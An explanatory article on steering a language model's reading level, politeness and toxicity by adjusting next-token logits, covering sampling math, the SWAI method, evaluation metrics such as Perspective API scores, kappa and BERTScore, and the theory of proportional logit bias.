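# Steering Reading Level, Politeness and Toxicity by Adjusting a Language Model's Logits

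## Logits, sampling and the places where control can enter

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. Before adding each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could add. Logit steering changes these scores before the program picks a token, to make the text simpler, more polite or less toxic. This doesn't require retraining the model, and a user can drop the change for the next request.

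By 2021, researchers were already steering text this way, but they took the steering signal from extra models that had to be trained first. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, asked whether word counts could provide the signal instead. Their method, SWAI (Statistical Writing style Aligned Inference), compares how often each word piece appears in, for example, news articles for beginners and the same articles for advanced readers, and uses the comparison to select which scores to raise.

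### One generation step

A language model generates text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can choose from. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the text so far is "The new rules will". Software splits this into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. The model turns the IDs into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise in turn. It then computes one logit for each vocabulary entry from the final activations. In this invented example, the logits are 3 for "help", 2 for "assist", 1 for "facilitate" and −2 for "purple".

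Logits are not probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function named softmax converts them. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

P(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

For "help" that gives 20.09 divided by 30.33, or about 66%.

Two more settings, temperature and truncation, usually act before a token is drawn. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between logits and makes the most probable token more probable, while a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Truncation then removes the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table uses a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, the settings An and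 colleagues chose for their experiments.

| Token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.8 | After top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 3 | 66.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| assist | 2 | 24.4% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| facilitate | 1 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| purple | −2 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |

"Help" and "assist" together reach 93.9%, just under the threshold, so "facilitate" stays and only "purple" is removed. A top-k of 2 would have removed "facilitate" as well. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods, that a fixed k discards good options when many tokens are about equally likely and keeps bad ones when only one or two make sense. Truncation matters for steering because several methods, including SWAI, use it to decide which tokens' logits they may adjust.

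Finally, the program draws a token at random according to the last column. If the draw gives "help", the text becomes "The new rules will help", and the procedure runs again with new logits. The program could instead take the top token every time, which is called greedy search, but Wang and colleagues note that this tends to produce repetitive and predictable text.

The "before" in the SWAI paper's title refers to a point in this loop. SWAI changes the logits at every step, after the model computes them and before the softmax, rather than once in advance. An and colleagues let their elementary-level articles run to 650 tokens, so one article can involve 650 adjustments. Each adjustment can also affect later steps, because the next logits depend on the words already chosen. Once "facilitate" is in the sentence, a formal continuation is probably more likely even without further adjustment.

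*DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) applies a similar score table to diffusion language models, which start from a block of masked positions and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

### Attributes and content

Reading level, politeness and toxicity are attributes, meaning they concern how a text is written rather than what it is about. Here is a request from one editor of a shared document to another, written at two reading levels and two levels of politeness.

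| | Curt | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Tell me why you took out my changes. | Could you please tell me why you took out my changes? |
| Harder | State your rationale for reverting my revisions. | I would be grateful if you could outline your rationale for reverting my revisions. |

All four requests ask for the same thing in different words. Some of the differences are in single tokens, such as "please" or "rationale", which a method that works on tokens can adjust directly. The indirectness of "I would be grateful if you could" is spread over a whole clause, so it is harder to control. Toxicity is harder to separate from content than reading level or politeness, because removing an insult also slightly changes what is said.

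The polite versions are also longer, although nobody asked for longer text. Attributes tend to change together like this, which is one of the main difficulties in controlling them.

### What control requires

A teacher who wants an easier version of a news article needs it to report the same facts, read as fluent English, and stay as polite and formal as the original. The teacher also needs to control how much easier the text becomes, since a class of ten-year-olds and a class of adult learners need different amounts of change.

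A single accuracy figure can hide failures on most of this list. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) therefore measured four attributes together: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They scored each from 0 to 1, so every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the point the model reached. They split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

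A hypothetical example with two attributes shows the difference. A text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested increase of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality rose by 0.2 in a total movement of 0.36, so the side-effect score is about 0.55.

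Across 2,048 rewriting requests, Chang and colleagues found a median steering error of 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 0.770 for choosing goal levels at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects. Requests to make text harder without changing its formality still made it more formal. The error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as those for harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that went with it.

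A model can avoid side effects by leaving the text unchanged. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B copied the source text word for word in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects but also no control. An evaluation therefore needs to check control and side effects together.

How well prompting works also depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict how text continues, while an instruction-tuned model is also trained to follow requests. An and colleagues ran SWAI on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B and compared it with prompting, also on a base model. A base model asked to rewrite a message politely may well continue with another instruction or a commentary on manners, so a poor result from prompting it is weak evidence about how an instruction-tuned model would respond to the same words.

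### Five places to intervene

Two surveys, one by Wang and colleagues and the other *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), divide the methods that act while a model is running into changes to the prompt, to the model's internal activations and to the next-token distribution. Control can also enter earlier, by retraining the model, or later, by having it write several texts and keeping the best.

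| Place | Training needed | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | The input text | A slightly longer input |
| Weights | Yes, usually on labelled examples | The weights, or a service that tunes them | A large cost once, then little or none per text |
| Activations | None in the simplest methods | The model's internal layers | A small addition at each step, more if a classifier guides it |
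| Logits | None with a score table, otherwise an auxiliary model | The logits, before sampling | A lookup and an addition at each step, or a run of every auxiliary model |
| Choice among finished texts | None if a formula can score them | The finished texts | One full generation per candidate, plus scoring |

Prompting is the obvious first method to try, but *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) calls it brittle because a model may not follow the instruction. Chang and colleagues reduced median miscalibration for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444 by explaining in the prompt how to make the change and removing a warning not to change anything else. Side effects remained severe with every wording they tried.

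Changing the weights takes fewer resources than it used to. Prefix-tuning, which learns a short string of numbers to place in front of the input, updates about 0.1% of a model's parameters. LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in each layer, doesn't slow the model down afterwards. Chang and colleagues used a form of LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B with steering error as the penalty, on reading difficulty and formality only. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The mean side-effect score did not improve (0.147 before, 0.160 after), so nearly all of the gain came from getting closer to the requested amount. This kind of control works only in the model that was trained, and a new attribute usually requires new data and more training.

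Methods that edit activations avoid retraining, but somebody has to choose the right layer for each model, and the edit can damage fluency.

A program can also exert control after sampling, by generating N texts and keeping the one that scores best. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) groups this with methods that work on partial or full sequences, whereas token-level methods typically need the model's logits or probabilities. With four attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, slightly better than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 reached with one attempt. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, one request can return up to 128 answers, and the customer pays for the tokens in all of them, including the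 answers the program discards.

Every attribute of a generated text comes from the tokens drawn from the model's final distribution, so An and colleagues regard that distribution as the natural place to act. Adjusting the logits with a score table adds very little computation. But a table that lists "help" as an easy word contains nothing about the sentence the word would go into, so any sense of meaning has to come from the model's own logits. How well the table's scores and those logits combine depends on how strongly the method applies the scores.

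Limited access to the logits is the more practical obstacle. In principle, logit steering only requires reading the logits and changing them before sampling. OpenAI documents a setting called `logit_bias` that takes a list of tokens, each with a number from −100 to 100, and adds those numbers to the logits before sampling. However, the list is sent with the request, so it can't respond to which tokens are plausible at a particular step. The API also reports the probabilities of at most 20 candidate tokens per position, while SWAI uses 100.

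Even these controls are disappearing from the newest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and token-probability settings from their requests whenever the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, lists `logit_bias` among the settings that reasoning models do not support. The October entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) says that temperature, top-p and top-k can each cause an error. For now, steering at every step mostly requires running open-weight models on one's own hardware, which is also how the research is done.

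## How reading level, politeness and toxicity are defined and measured

Steering with word counts requires labelled texts, and testing the method requires a way to label its output. The reading level labels come from rewritten news articles, the politeness labels from people who rated requests on a slider, and the toxicity labels from a commercial classifier that closes at the end of 2026. SWAI and its version for diffusion models use the same three datasets, so any weakness in the labels affects both sets of results.

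### Reading level

The best-known measure of reading level is a formula. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, adapted several older formulas for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. One result, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, turns two averages into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Here is the calculation for two passages of 100 words each.

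| | Easier passage | Harder passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 8 | 5 |
| Syllables | 140 | 160 |
| 0.39 × words per sentence | 4.88 | 7.80 |
| 11.8 × syllables per word | 16.52 | 18.88 |
| Grade, after subtracting 15.59 | 5.8 | 11.1 |

Longer sentences account for 2.9 of the 5.3 grades between the passages, and longer words account for the rest.

The Flesch–Kincaid grade depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word, so shuffling the words inside each sentence leaves it unchanged, and "banana" counts as harder than "qualm". Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests* reports a grade of −1.3 for Dr. Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham*. The bigger problem for steering is that a program can lower the grade just by ending sentences sooner. Splitting the harder passage's five sentences into eight, without changing any words, would lower its grade from 11.1 to 8.2.

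Language teachers more often use the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. These levels describe learners rather than texts, so someone has to work out what a text at each level looks like. Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, did this for Arabic by running a trained readability model with a 19-level scale on essays with known CEFR levels. The average score rose from 7.6 at A1 to 11.0 at B1, but was almost the same at C1 (12.8) and C2 (12.9). Of the 3,428 essays, 3,220 were synthetic, including all of those at A1 and C2, so the averages for those two levels are weak evidence of how real students write.

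Rabih and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to write new essays and checked both their predicted level and how closely they matched a profile of more than 40 grammar and vocabulary features. The second check can catch a text that gets the right grade for the wrong reason, such as the passage with the extra full stops. The prompts that worked best gave the CEFR level and a list of suitable words. The resulting essays had a similarity of 0.91 to the profiles, where 1 is a perfect match.

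The SWAI experiments use a simpler scale with three levels. *OneStopEnglish corpus* (Vajjala and Lučić, 2018) collected 189 news articles in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions, for 567 texts in total. Because all three versions of an article cover the same story, differences in word counts between the levels should come mostly from how the articles are written, not from their topics, which is very useful for a method that can't otherwise separate the two. However, the labels only rank versions of the same article, so the intermediate version of a difficult article could be harder than the advanced version of an easy one.

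### Politeness

Politeness has no standard formula, so researchers ask people to rate it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, took 10,957 requests from Wikipedia's discussion pages and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request had two sentences, the second a question. Five people rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The researchers put every rater's scores on a common scale, so that harsh and generous raters counted equally, then averaged the five scores for each request. A score of 0 is average, and the standard deviation is 0.7. All the raters lived in the United States, so the scores reflect American ideas of politeness.

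The researchers then looked for wording that went with high or low scores in the Wikipedia requests. The last column shows the percentage of requests with each cue that were in the most polite quarter. If a cue made no difference, this would be 25%.

| Cue | Example | Average score | In the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 | 78% |
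| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you", "Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you", "Will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Insisting on facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

"Please" is polite in the middle of a sentence and slightly rude at the start, where it usually introduces an order. A list that gives each word one score can't represent this difference, but a list that scores tokens can capture some of it, because tokenizers usually have separate tokens for "please" and "Please".

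A classifier can usually tell polite requests from impolite ones by their individual words. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained one classifier on individual words alone and another on words plus the cues, to separate the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. On Wikipedia, words alone gave 79.8% accuracy, words plus cues gave 83.8%, and a new group of human raters reached 86.7%. But when the researchers trained the word classifier on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 74.5% for one trained on Stack Exchange. A score table built from Wikipedia requests may also be less accurate on other text, such as customer emails.

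The requests in the middle are harder to label. On Wikipedia, all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. Low agreement is expected if those requests really are neutral, but it also means that neutral has no clear border. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues left the middle half out of their classification tests. An and colleagues test three classes, including neutral, which is a harder problem.

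### Toxicity

Researchers have mostly measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the API to build *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became a standard test. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and cut each sentence in half. A language model continues the first half, and the API scores the continuation. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic.

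RealToxicityPrompts reports two figures, both based on 25 continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts, these were 0.51 and 0.48. With 25 continuations per prompt, a model would also have a toxicity probability of 0.48 if each continuation had only a 2.6% chance of being toxic. The figure is therefore not the share of the model's text that is toxic.

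The benchmark paper also compared the API with its authors' judgments. Agreement was 88% on 100 human-written documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. The API was therefore less reliable on machine-written text, which the benchmark uses it to score.

Gehman and colleagues read the Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, and toxic text is much rarer in most real data. On balanced data, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%.

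The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the text was the same. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place in the ranking by share of toxic outputs.

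Newer API scores were usually lower, so a new steering method could look better than an old one simply because researchers scored its text later and copied the older method's results from a paper. For one detoxification method, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although its outputs had not changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every method's text at the same time.

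Rescoring doesn't remove bias, though. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which the API over-flagged African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. It also missed hate that depended on background knowledge rather than offensive words. Scores also varied by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A steering method could therefore lower its toxicity score partly by avoiding a dialect or the word "gay", and nobody could tell from the score alone.

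Some methods use the API for both training and evaluation. Gehman and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-2 further on web text that the API had rated non-toxic, and then used the API to measure the improvement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can learn the API's mistakes without being penalized for them in the evaluation. SWAI's toxicity table also relies on the API's labels, through RealToxicityPrompts, although An and colleagues use a language model as the judge.

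According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will stop working after December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old and new outputs together. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores provide a fixed reference, but they can't be used to score new text. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers.

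The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone. Newer models such as Llama Guard take the definition of harmful content from a prompt. This is more flexible, but researchers who use different prompts measure different things.

### From labels to scores

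When every output has a label, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outputs whose label matches the target. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is more common than the others. For example, if a user asks for 20 impolite, 60 neutral and 20 polite outputs, a system that ignores the instruction and writes neutral text every time still scores 60%.

| Target | Labelled impolite | Labelled neutral | Labelled polite |
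|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Polite | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Accuracy is 60%, which looks passable for a system with no control at all.

Precision and recall are computed for one class at a time. Recall is the share of texts with a given target that received the right label, here 100% for neutral and 0% for polite and impolite. Precision is the share of texts with a given label that had the matching target, here 60% for neutral. Precision for polite and impolite is undefined because no text received those labels, and software usually sets it to 0.

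A high precision or recall score can be misleading by itself. When An and colleagues tested prompting on toxicity, precision was 100% but recall was 0.5%. Prompting would get these scores if a user asked for 200 toxic texts and 200 non-toxic ones, and only one of the texts meant to be toxic, and none of the others, turned out toxic.

F1 combines the two and is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

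The F1 score is 0.75 for neutral and 0 for the other two classes. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, (0.75 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.25, so each class counts equally, whatever its size. But both macro F1 and accuracy treat all mistakes as equally bad. An article that should be elementary counts as the same error whether it comes out intermediate or advanced.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

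kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is each class's share of the targets multiplied by its share of the labels, summed over the classes. Here that is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. The observed agreement is also 0.6, so kappa is 0, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

Kappa doesn't show which classes the errors are in, and it depends on the mix of classes. It is 0 whenever every text has the same target, even if the labels vary. This may explain an odd result in the SWAI paper, where DExperts, an older method that steers with two extra language models, has an accuracy of 35.06% and a kappa of 0.000 on reading level. Its macro-averaged precision of 33.33% and recall of 11.69% are exactly what a single target for all the texts would produce. If that is the cause, kappa doesn't measure how well DExperts steered.

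These metrics don't measure text quality, so a system that answered every request for politeness with "Thank you so much!" could get a perfect score.

### Fluency and meaning

Researchers usually check fluency with perplexity. A second language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token))

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text, which people usually read as more fluent, but text that keeps repeating one phrase also has very low perplexity. Simple writing tends to have lower perplexity than complex writing, so a drop after steering towards the elementary level could just mean that the steering worked. Perplexities from different scoring models can't be compared.

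BERTScore estimates how well a rewrite preserves the original's meaning. It uses a model such as BERT or RoBERTa to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context. It then matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities in both directions. This gives credit for paraphrases, which counting shared words would miss. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" barely affects the score, although it could make a news report false.

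Copying the source is the easiest way to get a high BERTScore. An and Han saw a milder form of this with politeness requests. On one of their models, steering the internal activations gave a BERTScore of 0.398, compared with 0.369 for their own method, but it reached the target class only 31% of the time, while their method reached it 64% of the time. They suggest that activation steering kept more of the original text partly because it steered less.

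### Models as judges

Most of these scores depend on a judge model, a language model that reads each output and picks a label. Researchers can check the judge's accuracy by running it on the original texts, whose correct labels are known. When An and Han did this with GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, it matched the known labels on 89.4% of the OneStopEnglish texts but only 72.0% of the politeness requests.

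| Original label | Share the judge labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Elementary | 99.5% |
| Intermediate | 84.1% |
| Advanced | 84.7% |
| Polite | 59.2% |
| Neutral | 86.1% |
| Impolite | 51.2% |

The 72% result for politeness is weaker than it looks. The published percentages fit a sample of 200 requests, 108 of them neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored 54%. Kappa works out at about 0.50 for politeness and 0.84 for reading level. An and Han say the results support using the model as a judge, which seems fair for reading level. For politeness, the judge would miss about half of the impolite requests even if a steering method made every one clearly impolite.

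Part of the problem may be the judge's instructions, which are stricter about politeness than the human raters whose labels the judge is supposed to match. Under these instructions, indirect wording alone isn't enough for "polite", and a request without explicit courtesy should usually be labeled neutral. The judge labeled 134 of the 200 requests neutral. But the human raters gave requests with "could you" or "would you" an average score of 0.47, and about half of those requests were in the most polite quarter.

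Under the reading-level instructions, the judge must choose the lower level if a text is too garbled to rate reliably. A garbled text can therefore count as a success when the target is elementary, so elementary accuracy needs a separate check on fluency.

Good results on the original articles also don't guarantee good results on generated ones. Steered text can contain repetition or odd word choices that professional writers wouldn't produce, and the Perspective API agreed less with people on GPT-2's text than on human writing. GPT-5-mini may also have seen the OneStopEnglish articles in training, because they have been freely available since 2018. The best check is to have people label a sample of the steered texts.

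### Missing the target and changing something else

In their steerability study, Chang and colleagues used fixed rules rather than judge models for their main scores on all four attributes, so that a judge's mistake wouldn't look like a mistake by the model they were testing. They measured reading difficulty by Flesch-Kincaid grade, formality by the mix of parts of speech, and the other two attributes by vocabulary variety and word count. These scores are easy to reproduce, but they have the same flaws as the formulas. For example, splitting sentences lowers the reading difficulty score even if the text is no easier to understand.

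The 64 source texts were selected from 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses to cover the range of attributes as evenly as possible. Real chat logs would have been less balanced, because people often ask for text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. Each text had 32 goals. Each goal called for changing three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale and keeping the fourth the same.

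The prompt described each change in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. These words don't distinguish a requested change of 0.3 from one of 0.4, so the researchers grouped goals and results into the same bands before calculating errors.

Better prompts helped with one kind of error, miscalibration. With the best wording, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly lower median miscalibration than the 70B version had with the standard prompt (0.455), so better instructions helped about as much as switching to a model almost nine times the size. No wording solved the side effects, so a fair comparison between logit steering and prompting should use detailed instructions and also measure side effects. Chang and colleagues didn't test logit steering, and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

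Their training experiment on reading difficulty and formality shows why both miscalibration and side effects need to be measured. They tried the full steering error as the penalty, and also each of these two parts alone. For comparison, copying the source text unchanged gives a miscalibration of exactly 1 and no side effects.

| Penalty used in training | Mean miscalibration | Mean side effects |
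|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Side effects only | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Full steering error | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model was hardly better at making the requested change than copying the text. Penalising only miscalibration more than doubled the side effects. Penalising only side effects almost eliminated them, but the model then missed the requested change by more than if it had done nothing.

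Chang and colleagues also report that training with the full penalty made difficulty and formality more independent. Before training, side effects averaged 0.330 for requests that went against the usual link between the two and 0.216 for requests that followed it. After training, the averages were 0.317 and 0.322. The gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because side effects increased for requests that followed the link.

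## What adding a number to a logit does to the text

In logit steering, a person sets the size of the change instead of leaving the model to learn it in training. The person chooses a number, the logit bias δ, and a program adds it to the logits of selected tokens at every step. A short calculation shows how this changes the probabilities and why the same δ can transform one sentence but leave the next unchanged.

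### From a bias to a probability

In the softmax, a token with logit z has a weight of exp(z). Adding δ changes the weight to exp(z + δ), which equals e^δ × exp(z). If a program adds δ to every token in a set, the set's total weight grows by a factor of e^δ, while the weight of the other tokens stays the same. The odds of drawing a token from the set (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) therefore grow by exactly e^δ. For a set that started with probability p:

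new probability = p × e^δ / (1 − p + p × e^δ)

An and colleagues use a δ of 1.5 in SWAI, which multiplies the odds by 4.48.

| Probability before | Probability after δ = 1.5 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 23 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.8 |

The bias changes a token's probability most when the token is neither very likely nor very unlikely, which helps keep the text grammatical. Suppose a table for easy reading adds to the full stop's logit, because easy articles have shorter sentences. After "The new rules will", the bias might raise the probability of a full stop only from 0.0001 to about 0.0004. After "The new rules will help schools", where the sentence could end, it might raise it from 0.30 to 0.66.

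Small effects still add up over a long text. If a word has a probability of 0.01 at each of 100 independent steps, it appears at least once in 63% of texts. With the bias, it appears in 99%.

Only differences between logits affect the token probabilities. Adding 1.5 to every token's logit changes nothing, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. For the same reason, the bias has almost no effect at a step where all the plausible tokens are in the favoured set. Tokens within the set also keep their relative probabilities. If "help" was 2.7 times as likely as "assist" before both received the bias, it still is afterwards.

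Under greedy search, which always picks the token with the highest logit, this gradual effect becomes all-or-nothing. In the earlier example, "help" had a logit of 3 and "facilitate" a logit of 1. Adding a bias of 1.5 to "facilitate" raises its probability from 9% to 31%, but greedy search still picks "help". A bias just above 2 makes it pick "facilitate" every time.

OpenAI says that values between −1 and 1 make a token somewhat less or more likely, while values of −100 or 100 ban it or force the model to choose it. Adding 1 multiplies a token's odds by e^1, or about 2.7, while adding 100 multiplies them by e^100, a number with 44 digits. In one example on its help page, OpenAI adds 5 to the logit for "microwave" after the words "To reheat the soup, use a". This multiplies the word's odds by 148, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 60%. OpenAI recommends a smaller value if the model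 repeats "microwave" too often, which can happen because the bias still applies after the word has appeared.

Some text watermarks use the same operation, adding a constant to the logits of a pseudo-random set of tokens at each step so that software can later detect that those tokens appear more often than expected.

### Temperature changes the size of the bias

Temperature divides the logits, so it matters whether a program adds δ before or after applying it. If the program adds δ first, the effective bias is δ / T, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, a δ of 1.5 acts like 1.875 and multiplies the odds by 6.5. At a temperature of 2, it acts like 0.75 and multiplies them by 2.1.

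At a temperature of 0.8 without any bias, "facilitate" has a probability of 6.0%. Adding 1.5 to its logit before dividing by the temperature raises this to 29%, while adding it afterwards gives 22%. Two programs with the same δ can therefore steer by different amounts.

The order matters for truncation too. With a top-k of 2, truncating first removes "facilitate", so no bias can bring it back. Adding the bias first moves "facilitate" into second place, and truncation removes "assist" instead.

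### Why the bias should be proportional to the score

Adding a constant δ shifts the logits of a slightly easy word and a very easy word by the same amount. If each token has a score s for how well it fits the target, the bias can instead be proportional to s. Of all the next-token distributions with the same average score, the one this produces has the smallest KL divergence from the model's original distribution.

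Let p be the model's next-token distribution and q the adjusted one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved:

KL(q, p) = sum over tokens of q × ln(q / p)

It is 0 when the two are identical. A user who wants a high average score without moving far from the model can maximise

average score under q − τ × KL(q, p)

where τ sets the price of moving away. The solution is

q*(token) = p(token) × exp(s / τ) / Z

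where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the solution to get s = τ × ln(q* / p) + τ × ln Z, and put that into the quantity to maximise. What remains is τ × ln Z − τ × KL(q, q*). The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest, at 0, when q equals q*.

The solution adds s / τ to each token's logit. No other distribution reaches the same average score with less divergence. A constant bias of δ = 1 / τ is the special case where favoured tokens score 1 and the rest score 0.

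*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats decoding in general as a problem of this type, in which the candidate set limits which tokens q may use. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies the same solution to length. The score is a trained model's prediction of how much text will follow each candidate token, and a negative multiplier makes short answers more likely.

Errors in the score carry over into the text. If a table overrates "nice" as a sign of politeness, a bias proportional to the score will efficiently produce extra uses of "nice". Low divergence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a false detail adds little divergence if the model already gave it a fairly high probability.

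### The ideal rule

What score should a token have? For an attribute of the finished text, such as being elementary, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far + token)

The first factor is the model's usual probability for a token. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if the model adds that token and then continues normally. Here is the rule applied to "The new rules will", with invented figures in the third column.

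| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of an elementary article | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 66.2% | 30% | 19.9% | 78.6% |
| assist | 24.4% | 20% | 4.9% | 19.3% |
| facilitate | 9.0% | 5% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| purple | 0.4% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The products add up to 25.3%, the chance that the article would have been elementary without steering. Since multiplying a probability is the same as adding to a logit, the ideal bias for each token is the natural logarithm of its figure in the third column. The bias for "help" is 1.79 higher than the bias for "facilitate".

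If a program could apply this rule exactly at every step, every finished article would be elementary, and the total divergence over the whole article would be −ln 0.253, or about 1.4. A constant δ of 1.5 adds 0.22 at each step where the favoured set starts at 50%, so seven such steps already exceed that total. The constant bias also stays at full strength to the last word, while the ideal bias fades once the article is certain to be elementary, because every candidate then has a nearly 100% chance of leading to an elementary article.

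*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for any reward r given to a finished text. The ideal bias is the natural log of the average of exp(r / τ) over the model's possible continuations after the token. If the reward only separates success from failure and rules out failure completely, that average is the probability of success and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

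### What one number per token leaves out

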